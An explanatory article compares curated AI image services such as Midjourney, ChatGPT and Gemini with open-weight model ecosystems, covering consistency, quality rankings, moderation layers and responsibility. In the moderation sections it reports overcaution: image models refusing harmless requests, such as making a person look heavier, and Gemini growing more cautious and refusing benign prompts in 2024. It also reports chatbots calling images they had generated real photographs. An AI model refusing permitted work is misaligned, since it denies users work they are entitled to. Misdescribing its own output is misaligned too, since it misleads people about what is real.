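# Curated AI image services and open model ecosystems: consistency, quality, moderation and responsibility

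## How image generators are supplied, and where their outputs can be controlled

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an early one, DALL·E, in 2021, and DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion followed in 2022. People now use these programs for advertising, animation and design, and often for fun. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported that the company's products were generating 4 billion images a week.

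Companies supply image generators in two main ways. Some run a curated service, such as ChatGPT or Midjourney. They keep the model on their own servers, let customers send prompts to it, and choose the model, the default settings and the rules. Others publish the model itself as a file for anyone to download, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion and, in 2024, Black Forest Labs did with Flux. The people who modify these files and the sites that host and run the results form an open ecosystem. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study of image models on two hosting sites, distinguishes closed from open models by oversight. Every use of a closed model goes through its developer, whereas someone who has downloaded an open model can run and alter it without the developer's knowledge.

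The choice between a curated image service and an open model ecosystem affects how consistent the pictures look, whether anyone can stop a harmful one, and whom an injured person can hold responsible.

### From noise to a picture

Most of the well-known generators since 2022 have been diffusion models. To train one, a developer takes a very large number of captioned pictures and adds random noise to them, ranging from a faint grain to pure static. In the standard formulation, a noisy picture is x_t = a_t·x_0 + b_t·ε, where x_0 is the original, ε is the noise, and a_t and b_t set how much of each goes in at step t. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the step and the caption, and estimates ε. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error of this estimate.

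To make a new picture, the program runs the process in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the prompt to estimate which part of the picture is noise, and the program removes some of it. This repeats until a clean image of what the prompt describes remains. Some services have used another method. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, GPT Image models before gpt-image-2 began by producing image tokens, which are coded pieces of a picture.

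A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, and it stays the same until somebody changes it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, though the licence may still restrict what people do with it.

A random-number generator produces the starting noise, and the seed is the number that initializes the generator. The same seed gives the same noise, so with the same checkpoint, prompt and settings it should give the same picture.

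Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a user who wants better pictures of livestock might train the model further on photographs of cows. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that takes little computing power. It leaves the original weights W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to the weights to give W + BA. For a block of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 8 adjusts 16,000. Hawkins and colleagues put the training time at around 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. The result is a small add-on file, also called a LoRA, that steers the model towards a particular look, object or person and that people can share separately from the model.

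### One prompt, two routes

OpenAI demonstrates its image tool with a harmless prompt, a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". A curated service puts this prompt through several stages before returning a picture.

The user first needs an account, and a business that wants to connect its own software may also have to verify its identity. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, a language model then compares the request with the company's policy and can refuse it before it reaches the image model.

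The chat model also rewrites the prompt. In the example on OpenAI's *Image generation* page for its chat tool, the user's prompt leaves open which animal wears the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds unrequested details, describing both animals as "cute and friendly" and the style as warm. OpenAI rewrites prompts to get better pictures, but rewriting can also serve as a safeguard. When Microsoft hosted DALL·E 3, it told customers that the rewriting, which they could not switch off, steered prompts away from public figures, studios' characters and sexual or violent content.

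A safety model then checks all the text and pictures going into the image model (input filtering) and the finished picture before the user sees it (output classification). It can block the request at either point. A picture that gets through carries two provenance marks, which let other people find out where it came from. One is metadata in C2PA, an industry-standard format for recording a file's origin. The other is SynthID, an invisible watermark in the image itself, developed by Google DeepMind.

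OpenAI continues to monitor use offline after delivering outputs. For biological misuse, it combines automated detection with human reviewers and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of abuse. Such review requires a log of each user's requests.

Most of these steps are absent when the model runs on a home computer. The user downloads a checkpoint once, loads it into a program and types the same sentence. No company reads the prompt, and nothing rewrites it unless the user has installed software that does so, so the scarf may end up on either animal. The developer may have shipped a safety filter with the model, but the user decides whether it runs. The program saves the picture straight to the disk, with a provenance mark only if the program adds one, and no outside party keeps a log.

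The user can also fix the seed, say at 0, to get the same cat again tomorrow. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility* describes several obstacles to this in Diffusers, its software library for running such models. The random-number generator changes state whenever the program draws from it, so the user has to reset it before each picture. Graphics chips and ordinary processors generate random numbers differently, and Hugging Face recommends using the ordinary processor. Some calculations vary slightly from run to run, and the strictly repeatable versions can be slower. Even with these precautions, Hugging Face's *Create reproducible pipelines* tells users to expect pictures made from the same seed on different platforms to match only within a certain tolerance.

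### Where someone can step in

The table lists the points at which someone can prevent an image from being made, limit its spread or punish its maker, and what happens to each one once the model weights are on a user's own machine.

| Control point | Who holds it | After the download |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | Remains in the weights, but fine-tuning can add what the developer left out |
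| Trained-in refusal | The developer | Remains in the weights, but fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Input filters and output classifiers | Whoever runs the model | Remain only if the user keeps them |
| Account bans | The service | No effect on local use |
| Hosting sites | The site's owner | Can stop new downloads from that site; existing copies stay |
| Payment firms | Card networks and processors | Can put pressure on sites; no effect on local use |
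| Law | Legislatures, courts and police | Remains, and applies to the user |

Developers apply the first controls. OpenAI, for instance, filters its training data to reduce personal information and explicit material. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests or respond with something harmless. It is usually hard for users to tell how much this training contributes compared with filters, because they see only the combined result.

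OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how many images broke the company's policy before any filter acted. Testers used prompts designed to provoke violations. In the ordinary mode, 685 of 3,112 images (22.0%) broke the policy. The check on prompts caught 529 of them and the check on images caught 598. Together they caught 658, which left 27. In thinking mode, which OpenAI had trained to turn bad requests into safe ones, only 464 of 6,944 images (6.7%) broke the policy before filtering. The filters caught a smaller share of these, 87.5% against 96.1% in the ordinary mode, but the end results were nearly identical, with 99.1% of images in the ordinary mode and 99.2% in thinking mode either acceptable or blocked.

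Without its filters, the ordinary mode would have delivered a violating image more than 20% of the time on these prompts, instead of less than 1%. An automated grader at OpenAI judged the images, and because the prompts were hostile, the rates don't show how often harm arises in everyday use. OpenAI has not published these weights either. But the figures suggest how much can depend on filters, which someone running a model at home can leave out.

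Limits that a developer has trained into the weights are copied with the file, but they may not last. Hawkins and colleagues consider it difficult for developers of open models to rule out deepfakes (realistic synthetic pictures of identifiable people) because fine-tuning works so well.

Hosting sites come next in the chain. Large ones such as Hugging Face and Civitai can restrict or remove a model that they think is likely to cause harm, which matters because most people have to find a model somewhere. But they cannot remove models that are shared only elsewhere. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who make and share image models as individuals. Twelve released models in private groups on the chat platform Discord, and six of them released models nowhere else. The sample is too small to establish how common this is, but it shows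 that a model can circulate without ever appearing on a public site.

Payment firms have influence over sites that charge for hosting or for image generation, because a card network or processor can refuse to serve such sites, but they have no influence over someone who runs a free model file at home.

Law applies on both routes because it binds people and companies whatever software they use. It can forbid someone to make or share an image, oblige a site to act on complaints, or require a provider to mark its output. Hawkins and colleagues cite the EU's Digital Services Act for the duty to handle complaints and its AI Act for the duty to mark output. But when someone generates an image at home, the law can mostly be enforced only afterwards. The police have to learn of the image and find the person responsible, and no service has a log to give them.

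### Services that combine the two

Several of these controls depend on who runs the model. Even when the weights are public, a company can load the model onto its own servers and take prompts from customers, as some model marketplaces do. Kang and colleagues describe sites with web-based training tools, and note that Civitai's users can combine two models on the site without a powerful computer of their own. Whoever owns the servers can require an account, filter prompts, inspect pictures and keep a log, much as OpenAI can. The remaining difference is that dissatisfied customers with the right hardware can download the weights and run the model themselves.

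With a closed model, by contrast, the developer keeps the weights, and outsiders' software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). When OpenAI opened gpt-image-1 to other companies in 2025, it kept ChatGPT's safeguards and the C2PA metadata. It also let those companies set moderation to "auto" or the less restrictive "low".

Google offered more settings for Imagen, an earlier family of image models. Google Cloud's *Generate deterministic images* lists three thresholds for the safety filter, a setting that allowed all people, adults only or no people in the pictures, and an option to turn off the watermark. A business that builds an app on such an interface therefore has some control over the outputs, within limits that the model's developer sets. The app's users may not know which settings the business chose.

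### Steady quality, repeatability and known rules

People who call an image generator predictable can mean different things. Some mean that its pictures are about equally good from one prompt to the next. Others mean repeatability, so that they can get the same picture again next year. Still others mean that they know the rules in advance, and so know what the generator will refuse.

Curated services tend to produce more consistent quality because one company tunes the model for everyone and rewrites vague prompts before they reach it. Google turned on prompt rewriting by default for Imagen and warned that turning it off might reduce image quality and make images match the prompt less closely. When people run an open model at home, the result depends on their choice of checkpoint, LoRA, settings and wording. By early 2025, Hugging Face already hosted more than 3,000 variants of Flux.

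The evidence for this advantage comes largely from the companies' own product descriptions, and the advantage is incomplete. OpenAI concedes in its guide to the Images 2.5 models that they may fail to keep a recurring character or a brand's design consistent across pictures. It promotes the newer Images 2.6 as better at maintaining this consistency during editing. A LoRA trained for a single character or style may still be more consistent.

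Images are easier to reproduce with a stored checkpoint because the file does not change. A user who also keeps the seed, settings and software can regenerate a picture years later. Old checkpoints stay in use. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues did their study in early 2025.

By contrast, services retire their models, and customers cannot keep a copy. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set 12 May 2026 as the end date for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. gpt-image-1.5, released in December 2025, had a shutdown date of 1 December 2026. The next version, gpt-image-2, came out in April 2026 and shuts down on 10 February 2027, less than ten months later. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice for image models, compared with six months for its generally available models, but reserves the right to retire models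 sooner for safety or compliance reasons. In some cases, a customer may be able to arrange continued access on dedicated capacity.

Even while a hosted model is running, the same prompt can give different pictures. Microsoft pointed out that the prompt-rewriting step for DALL·E 3 was itself random, so one prompt could lead to many variants. OpenAI lists size, quality and file format among the output options for its chat tool, but no seed. Imagen accepted a seed, and Google Cloud stated that the same seed would always return the same images, provided the customer turned the watermark off.

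Google then withdrew the Imagen models, with all of them due to shut down as early as 17 August 2026, according to *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, a notice from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. Developers can also lose functions when a model is withdrawn. In a 2026 thread on a Google developer forum, *Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30*, one developer could not find a replacement that accepted a mask, which marks the part of a picture to edit. Another planned to move to a Flux model.

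Neither route does especially well at making the rules known. Services publish their policies but enforce them with classifiers that customers cannot examine. When OpenAI blocks an API request, it may report whether the input or the output triggered the block and name a broad category such as violence, but it withholds the classifier's own labels and scores.

What a service blocks can also change between versions. OpenAI ran the same provocative prompts through Images 2.0 and Sunburst, one of the two models in Images 2.5. For prompts about hate, the share blocked fell from 16.9% to 11.9%, and the share that produced a safe picture rose from 82.7% to 87.7%. The share that produced a harmful picture that got through stayed at 0.36%. Sunburst therefore serves users better, because they get more pictures with no measured loss of safety. But users can't fully rely on their experience with one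 version to predict how the next will respond.

A downloaded model comes with a licence that the user can read beforehand, and the law is also public, but the software does not necessarily enforce either.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each case involving Midjourney, Civitai or a court in a copyright dispute. One is about consistency, meaning how far users can count on steady quality, repeatable results and rules they know. Another is about quality, meaning how good the pictures are and for what purpose, since a model that excels at one style may be poor at everything else.

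Moderation depends on who can stop a harmful picture and whether they do, two questions that people often merge. A company that passes every image through its own servers has central control, but it can still write permissive rules or leave a check switched off. A hosting site has much weaker means of control, but may use all of them.

Those responsible for a generated image may include the developer of the model, the person who fine-tuned it, the site that hosted it and the user who typed the prompt. EU law separates the provider, who puts an AI system on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. On a curated service, the developer and the operator are usually one company, so at least one responsible party is easy to identify. In an open ecosystem, the parties may not know each other. Kang and colleagues report that people who fine-tune models often know little about how the original developer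 trained the base model, or about what others will later do with their version.

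## Midjourney: one company and one house model

Midjourney, a company in San Francisco, develops its own image models and runs them on its own servers. Subscribers type prompts on its website or on the chat platform Discord. The company offers no API, with rare exceptions, so other businesses cannot build apps on its models and choose looser settings, as they can with OpenAI's models. Midjourney alone decides how its model behaves by default and what people may make with it.

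### A house style and how users adjust it

Midjourney keeps several versions of its model running and makes one the default, which in late 2026 is V8.2. *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (Crosley, 2026) dates the switch to V8.2 to 24 July. Users who don't change the settings get this version and the look Midjourney has given it.

Part of that look comes from subscribers' preferences. Midjourney asks them to rank sample images, and its *V8.1 Updates* reported that their ratings were helping to improve the quality of V8.2. *Midjourney 8.2*, a guide from VidMuse, which sells AI video tools, quotes the aim of making the new version's images "more creative, bold, sophisticated, edgy and fresh". The guide also says that V8.2 produces fewer random low-quality pictures.

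The model also applies a default style. A prompt such as "a fox in the snow" doesn't specify the light, the framing or whether the picture is a photograph or a painting, so the model chooses them. *Midjourney 5.1* (Willison, 2023) reports that Midjourney described V5.1, an earlier version, as "more opinionated" than V5 and much easier to use with short prompts. The company made V5.1 the default a day after releasing it. Users who want a more literal result can turn on the Raw setting, which removes the default styling.

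Subscribers can also set their own style. A style reference is a picture or a code whose look the model applies to new images, and a moodboard does the same with a collection of pictures. A personalization profile adapts the model to a subscriber's taste, using images they have rated. For recurring characters, Midjourney offers an edit model, which it opened to everyone on 27 August 2026. According to Crosley, it follows written instructions and can combine up to four reference images.

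An illustrator making a picture book about a fox could combine these tools, using a style reference for the watercolour look and giving the edit model a picture of the fox. In October 2026, gen-ai.news' *Alpha Changelog* (2026) reported that Midjourney's test site now let users set default parameters for a folder, so the illustrator would not have to enter the same settings for every page.

### When the default changes

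V6.1 was Midjourney's default model for ten and a half months and V7 for almost a year, but V8.1 was the default only from 10 June to 23 July 2026. When the default changes, existing pictures stay as they are, but a prompt that names no version goes to the new model and may produce a different-looking picture.

When V8.1 replaced V7, Midjourney assured users that style references, personalization and aesthetics would stay consistent. The change to V8.2 seems to have been less smooth. Prompt FAQs' *V8.1 Community Release Notes* (2026), which is based on users' findings, recommends side-by-side tests because saved moodboards and style references may behave differently in V8.2.

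Some functions disappear altogether. The compatibility chart in Midjourney's *Version*, a help page from mid-2026, lists Character Reference for V6 but not V7. V7 instead has Omni Reference, which carries a character or object over from a picture. V8.1 launched with neither. Midjourney later accepted Omni Reference in V8 prompts by passing those jobs to V7. Crosley warns in *Midjourney V8 vs V7* that users could get V7's look while believing they were using V8. The edit model has since replaced both functions in the V8 versions.

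Users of Niji, a separate series of anime models that Midjourney develops with Spellbrush, waited longer. Niji 6 had Character Reference, but a replacement didn't arrive until Niji 8 on 24 November 2026, when niji・journey's *Welcome to Niji 8!* (2026) acknowledged that many users had missed Character Reference.

The illustrator can avoid most of this by adding "--v 7" to each prompt or choosing V7 in the settings. Midjourney has kept old versions available longer than OpenAI has recently. V6, from December 2023, was still on Midjourney's chart in mid-2026, and *Legacy Features* documents versions back to the first. Midjourney can remove test versions sooner. V8.0 Alpha lasted from 17 March to 24 July 2026.

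But Midjourney does not promise to keep any version. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 27 May, allow it to change the art style, algorithms and features. Midjourney asks customers not to "create any dependencies on any attributes of the Services", and it accepts no liability for harm to those who do.

### How far a seed reproduces an image

Midjourney accepts any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295 as a seed. It describes seeds in V8.1 as "99% identical" but does not define the percentage, so it is unclear whether the remaining 1% would be visible. Midjourney's *Seeds* recommends using them for experiments, such as changing one word of a prompt while keeping the starting noise fixed. It advises against using them to save a style or character, and tells users to assume that a seed may stop working as expected after a break.

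One likely reason is that a version can change without getting a new number. In *V8.1 Updates*, Midjourney announced that it had improved V8.1's sharpness and image quality, most noticeably for style references and moodboards. It also temporarily made standard definition the default to save computing power during a server move. Someone who repeated an old prompt with "V8.1" and the same seed could therefore have got a different picture.

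A studio that runs an open-weight model can prevent such changes by storing the checkpoint, any LoRAs and the exact software, along with each picture's full prompt, seed, image size and number of denoising steps. Runware's *Seed*, documentation from a model-hosting company, states that the same seed and parameters produce identical output every time. A change of platform can still alter the result slightly, so a studio that needs an exact match would also keep the original type of hardware.

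Suppose a client returns after three years and wants the fox on page 12 to wear a red scarf. The studio can load the old files and regenerate page 12 with a changed prompt. The new words may alter other parts of the picture too, but the model and its style will be the same. The Midjourney illustrator can give the finished picture to whatever edit model the company then offers. That model may do the job just as well or better, but the illustrator can't check in advance.

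To maintain the archive, the studio has to buy or rent hardware, keep old software working and test any newer model before adopting it. Being able to reproduce an image exactly three years later is worth little to someone who needs a single good picture today.

### The rules and who enforces them

Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* require all content to be "safe for work", which excludes nudity, sexualized imagery and gore, including blood and pictures of shootings. Users may not make images of real people that could be used to harass, abuse or defame them. Midjourney also bans images meant to deceive, and any made for a political campaign or to influence an election. Outside researchers have tested this kind of rule on several services, as the next section describes. The guidelines cover private images as well as public ones.

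Midjourney first screens inputs automatically and blocks some text and images. The Australian online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that the company bans certain words in prompts. Midjourney warns that an unblocked input may still break the rules. Moderators can warn, temporarily suspend or block users. Anyone who tries to break the rules with the image editor faces suspension or a ban without a refund, and the company promises especially strict action over sexualized images of real people.

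The guidelines describe automatic blocking only for inputs. Midjourney asks users to delete finished images that turn out indecent by accident and to report other people's violations. Most images are public by default, so many people can spot a violation. Subscribers to the more expensive plans can keep their images private with Stealth mode. The same rules apply to private images, but fewer people can report violations. Midjourney may inspect finished images without disclosing it, so outsiders cannot tell how large this gap in oversight is.

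Midjourney's written rules have changed less than its model. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, had recorded no change on its *Midjourney Community Guidelines* page by 21 October 2026. But Midjourney can adjust its filter without editing the guidelines, and it reserves the right to act against people who violate only the spirit of the rules. Its terms also let it ban anyone at any time for any reason.

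Those terms place most of the responsibility on the customer. Customers own the images they make, as far as the law allows, although companies with more than $1 million in yearly revenue need one of the more expensive plans. They are responsible for everything they upload or generate, and must make sure that it is legal and that they have the necessary rights. If someone sues Midjourney over a customer's use of the service, the customer must cover the company's costs, including lawyers' fees, to the extent the law permits.

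Midjourney also caps its total liability to a customer at the amount the customer paid in the 12 months before the claim. Disputes go to arbitration in California instead of court.

These clauses govern the relationship between Midjourney and its customers. They don't normally bind outsiders, such as a person whose face appears in an image, and film studios have sued Midjourney itself over copyright. An injured outsider can also complain to the company, which has an address for takedown requests. Midjourney may give the authorities a user's email address, usage history and IP addresses.

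### How a preference ranking works

People often justify this degree of control by saying that it gives better pictures. The best-known evidence on quality comes from public rankings in which people vote on pairs of images. Voters for Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* choose between two images made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which.

The ranking turns these votes into Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is:

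P = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

With equal ratings, d is 0 and P is 50%. A gap of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64%. With a gap of 400 points, the higher-rated model should win ten times for every loss, or 91% of the time. Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged.

In April 2026, Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 led Arena, a rival leaderboard, by more than 240 points, the widest gap in that leaderboard's history. Under the formula, a lead of that size means winning about 80% of votes, so people still prefer the other picture in about one comparison in five.

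The size of a lead also varies between leaderboards. In June, Artificial Analysis had GPT Image 2 only 84 points above Google's Nano Banana 2, which corresponds to winning 62% of votes between the two. Different prompts, different voters and the two months between the figures may each explain part of the difference.

### Closed and open models in late 2026

At the end of September 2026, closed models held the first 17 places on Artificial Analysis's list. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with 1195 points, and GPT Image 2 had 1171. The best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, was 18th with 1035. By the formula, people would choose Sunburst over it about 72% of the time, and GPT Image 2 about 69%.

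Midjourney did much worse. Its highest entry, an early version of V7 from April 2025, was 112th with 878 points. More than twenty open-weight models ranked above it, and Qwen-Image-2.1 would beat it in about 71% of comparisons. *Image Generators in the Arena*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that V6 led the same ranking when it was new, winning 71% of its matches. In September 2026, V6 was 115th.

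The list included no V8 model, so it cannot show how good Midjourney's current default is. The V7 rating is based on fewer than 2,000 votes, compared with more than 13,000 for Sunburst, although its margin of error is only about 10 points. The list does show that central control and tuning to users' taste did not keep V7 ahead of models that anyone can download.

It is harder to tell whether the gap between closed and open models is growing. In December 2025, the best closed model was 112 points above the best downloadable one on LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025). Nine months later, the gap was 160 points on Artificial Analysis's list. But ratings can shift even when the models stay the same. On Artificial Analysis's list, GPT Image 2's lead over NVIDIA's open-weight Cosmos3 grew from 109 points in June to 178 in September.

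Developers' benchmarks measure particular abilities rather than general appeal. In November 2026, Chen, Liu, Tu and colleagues presented Nemotron-Labs-Image, a new open-weight model from NVIDIA, in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*. They tested it alone and as part of a larger system. In that system, a language model plans the picture, the image model makes up to four candidates for each request, and a model that can interpret images picks the best. For designs such as slides and web pages, the system can also write code and repair mistakes. One version uses NVIDIA's models for this work and another uses OpenAI's closed GPT-6.

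| Benchmark | GPT Image 2 | Nemotron-Labs-Image alone | With NVIDIA's agents | With GPT-6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (following the prompt) | 89.0 | 81.0 | 86.4 | 92.9 |
| GenEval2 (its successor) | 81.0 | 31.7 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| LongTextBench (long text in the picture) | 96.0 | 94.3 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| CVTG-2K (complex text in the picture) | 90.0 | 84.1 | 89.6 | 92.5 |
| OneIG (broad range of abilities) | 51.6 | 52.8 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
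| Qwen-Image-Bench (realism and creativity) | 65.2 | 46.4 | 51.3 | 52.5 |
| BizGenEval (slides, posters, charts) | 83.2 | not reported | 64.7 | 86.0 |

Used alone, NVIDIA's model trails GPT Image 2 on five of the six benchmarks with scores for both, including GenEval2, where the gap is almost 50 points. With GPT-6, it leads on five of seven benchmarks, but that version depends on a closed model. Chen and colleagues took the scores for other companies' models from published reports and leaderboards, so the test conditions may have differed.

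Other open-weight models are stronger on some tests. SenseNova-U1.5, a much smaller model, scores higher than GPT Image 2 on GenEval and on both tests of text in pictures. Open models fall furthest behind in commercial design. On BizGenEval, the best score that Chen and colleagues list for an open-weight model working alone is 13.2, compared with 83.2 for GPT Image 2.

### Does curation give better images?

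The rankings support the narrower claim that people usually prefer pictures from the best closed models to those from the best open ones, but they don't show that curation is the reason. OpenAI and Google may also have more computing power and better training data, which would help them even if they published their weights. Midjourney's low position suggests that curation alone is not enough for a high ranking.

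NVIDIA's experiment comes closer to testing curation, because the image model stays the same while the system around it changes. Adding NVIDIA's agents raised the model's GenEval2 score from 31.7 to 52.6, and its score on WISE, which tests whether pictures reflect knowledge of the world, from 46.3 to 88.6. A curated service can plan pictures and select among candidates for every customer, but people who run open models can do the same if they have the hardware and know how to set up the software. The experiment did not measure how much each step contributed.

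Much of the disagreement over quality comes from comparing different users. The best achievable result can be very good even when the typical one is poor, because a skilled user can rewrite the prompt, train a LoRA and discard the failures. If a model gives an acceptable picture 20% of the time, a beginner who makes one picture has a 20% chance of success. Someone who makes eight has a chance of 1 - 0.8^8, or about 83%, of getting at least one acceptable picture, assuming that the attempts are independent.

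Preference rankings measure neither of these directly. Voters compare one picture from each model, made from the same prompt, so a ranking reflects average appeal without further work by a user. It does not show what an expert could achieve with a LoRA and many attempts, or how results suffer when beginners write vague prompts or choose an unsuitable checkpoint. The tested settings can also be generous. The entries for OpenAI's models used the "high" or "max" quality setting, at about $211 per 1,000 images, compared with $12 for the open-weight FLUX.2 [dev].

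Curation probably helps beginners most, since they depend on the defaults. Midjourney's styling can turn a vague prompt into an attractive picture, and users don't have to choose among thousands of checkpoints. But Willison (2026) attributes Midjourney's early success partly to its public Discord channels, where people had to share their prompts and could learn from each other's experiments. eSafety observes that experienced users still write detailed prompts that specify lighting or a type of camera lens.

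Newer versions may also do less of this work for the user. Midjourney warned that Niji 7 was more literal than its predecessor, so broad or "vibey" prompts might work differently, and Crosley says the V8 models execute a prompt where V7 interpreted it. This suits an illustrator with exact instructions better than a beginner with a vague idea. A direct test, which neither leaderboard provides, would give beginners the same task on Midjourney and on an open model at home, and have strangers judge the first picture each person made.

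## Gemini and ChatGPT: rules that change for every user at once

Google and OpenAI offer image generation inside Gemini and ChatGPT, general chatbots that people also use for homework, office work and news. Requests therefore range from a drawing for a history lesson to a joke about a president or a realistic picture of a polling station. The companies have changed which of these they allow several times since 2024. Because they run the models on their own servers, a new rule or a mistake can reach every user within days.

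### What each layer catches

The stages a prompt passes through in ChatGPT catch different problems and make different mistakes. The chat model can refuse a request before image generation starts, but it may also refuse harmless requests on delicate subjects. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gives two examples in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). An earlier model refused to make a person in a picture look heavier, or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. Jang thought these refusals wrongly implied that such features were offensive.

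Prompt rewriting alters a request instead of refusing it. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, sent DALL·E 3 thousands of prompts that each named a politician. After OpenAI's automatic rewriting, only 1% still contained a politician's name, and these names remained mostly because the rewritten text treated J.D. Vance's surname as a first name. The rest of each prompt kept much the same meaning. For example, a request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became one for an unnamed white male politician among lively crowds. This prevents fake pictures of Walz, but it also gives someone who wanted a harmless picture of him a picture of someone else.

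In Images 2.5, OpenAI's input filter analyses text and uploaded pictures together to detect malicious edits. A photograph of a mayor and an instruction to add handcuffs are each harmless, but together they produce a fake arrest. A cartoonist might want the same edit as satire, and the filter has little information about what the user plans to do with the picture.

The output classifier can catch harmful details that the prompt did not mention. OpenAI tested Sunburst, one of the Images 2.5 models, with hostile prompts and got the following results.

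| Subject of the prompts | Safe picture | Blocked | Harmful picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Other wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All subjects tested | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

Sexual prompts rarely led to a safe picture, so protection depended almost entirely on blocking. Most political prompts led to a picture that OpenAI's automated grader rated safe. The percentages for political prompts are based on very few failures, because 0.35% would be one harmful picture from about 280 prompts, compared with three for Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two versions in the share of harmful pictures shown in any category. In tests reported in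 October 2026, newer image models from both OpenAI and Google could still produce nudity.

Restricting or banning accounts addresses behaviour that becomes suspicious only over many requests. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent journalists and write their articles. Any single article might have looked ordinary. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) promises to restrict or end a user's access for election abuse. A mistaken ban harms the user more than a mistaken refusal, since it can also cut them off from everything else they do with the chatbot.

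Provenance marks help identify AI images but do not stop anyone from making them. OpenAI uses both C2PA metadata, which can carry more information, and a SynthID watermark, which can survive a screenshot. It has previewed a public website that checks for both in images from its own tools. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires companies to put provenance data in generated images and offer free detection tools. EU law also requires AI images to be marked.

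The marks help only if someone looks for them. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested chatbots after the Californian law took effect. Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) reports that most did not look for the labels. In Hendrix's interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), the centre's Lawrence Norden said that one company's detection tool may not be able to read another's marks. In the centre's earlier tests, chatbots had described pictures they had made themselves as real photographs.

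Google combines similar measures. Its 2024 technical report on Imagen 3, the model that Gemini later used for pictures of people, describes training data filters, filters in the finished product and SynthID watermarks.

### The price of an extra safeguard

Adding a layer of moderation usually prevents some harmful pictures and blocks some harmless ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports both effects for the image generator that the company launched in March 2025. With filters on the image system alone, 4.5% of attempts in one test produced a harmful picture, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When OpenAI added the chat model's own refusals, harmful results fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%.

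Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how common harmful requests are. If 1% of a million requests were harmful and the same rates applied, the extra refusals would prevent 160 harmful pictures but also turn away about 84,000 harmless requests. Everyday requests are probably easier to judge than test prompts, so the real number of wrongful refusals should be smaller. But OpenAI's products generate billions of images a week, so even one wrongful refusal per thousand images would mean millions a week.

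The acceptable rate of wrongful refusals also depends on the harm they prevent. Few people would object to a high rate if it prevented sexual images of children, but the same rate would be hard to justify for mildly rude cartoons. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 includes no comparable score for wrongly refused requests, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the newer safeguards are more precise.

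### Gemini's historical pictures in February 2024

Google's most public failure with image generation involved a setting it had introduced for a reasonable purpose. Image models learn from pictures in which some groups appear far more often than others, so a plain request for a doctor may produce one white man after another. When Google added image generation to its chatbot in early February 2024, it tuned the system to show a range of people.

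Users could not see how the tuning worked. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face who had worked at Google, told the *Washington Post* that Google might be adding ethnic terms to prompts behind the scenes, so that a request for a portrait of a chef could become one for an Indigenous chef. She also thought Google might be favouring some finished images over others.

The setting made sense for pictures of chefs, but Gemini also applied it to pictures of historical subjects. By 21 February, users were sharing pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War, and of American founding fathers who were not white. Other users complained that Gemini refused requests for pictures of white people. Google acknowledged the inaccuracies that day, and on 22 February it stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

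On 23 February, Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive then responsible for the product, explained that Google had failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range of people. The model had also become more cautious over time than Google intended, and treated some harmless prompts as sensitive. As a result, it overcompensated on some requests and refused others without good reason. He said users who ask for a particular kind of person, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture.

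Gemini resumed making pictures of people only in late August 2024, when Google introduced Imagen 3. Paying subscribers got the feature first, and it still excluded realistic images of identifiable people and any pictures of minors.

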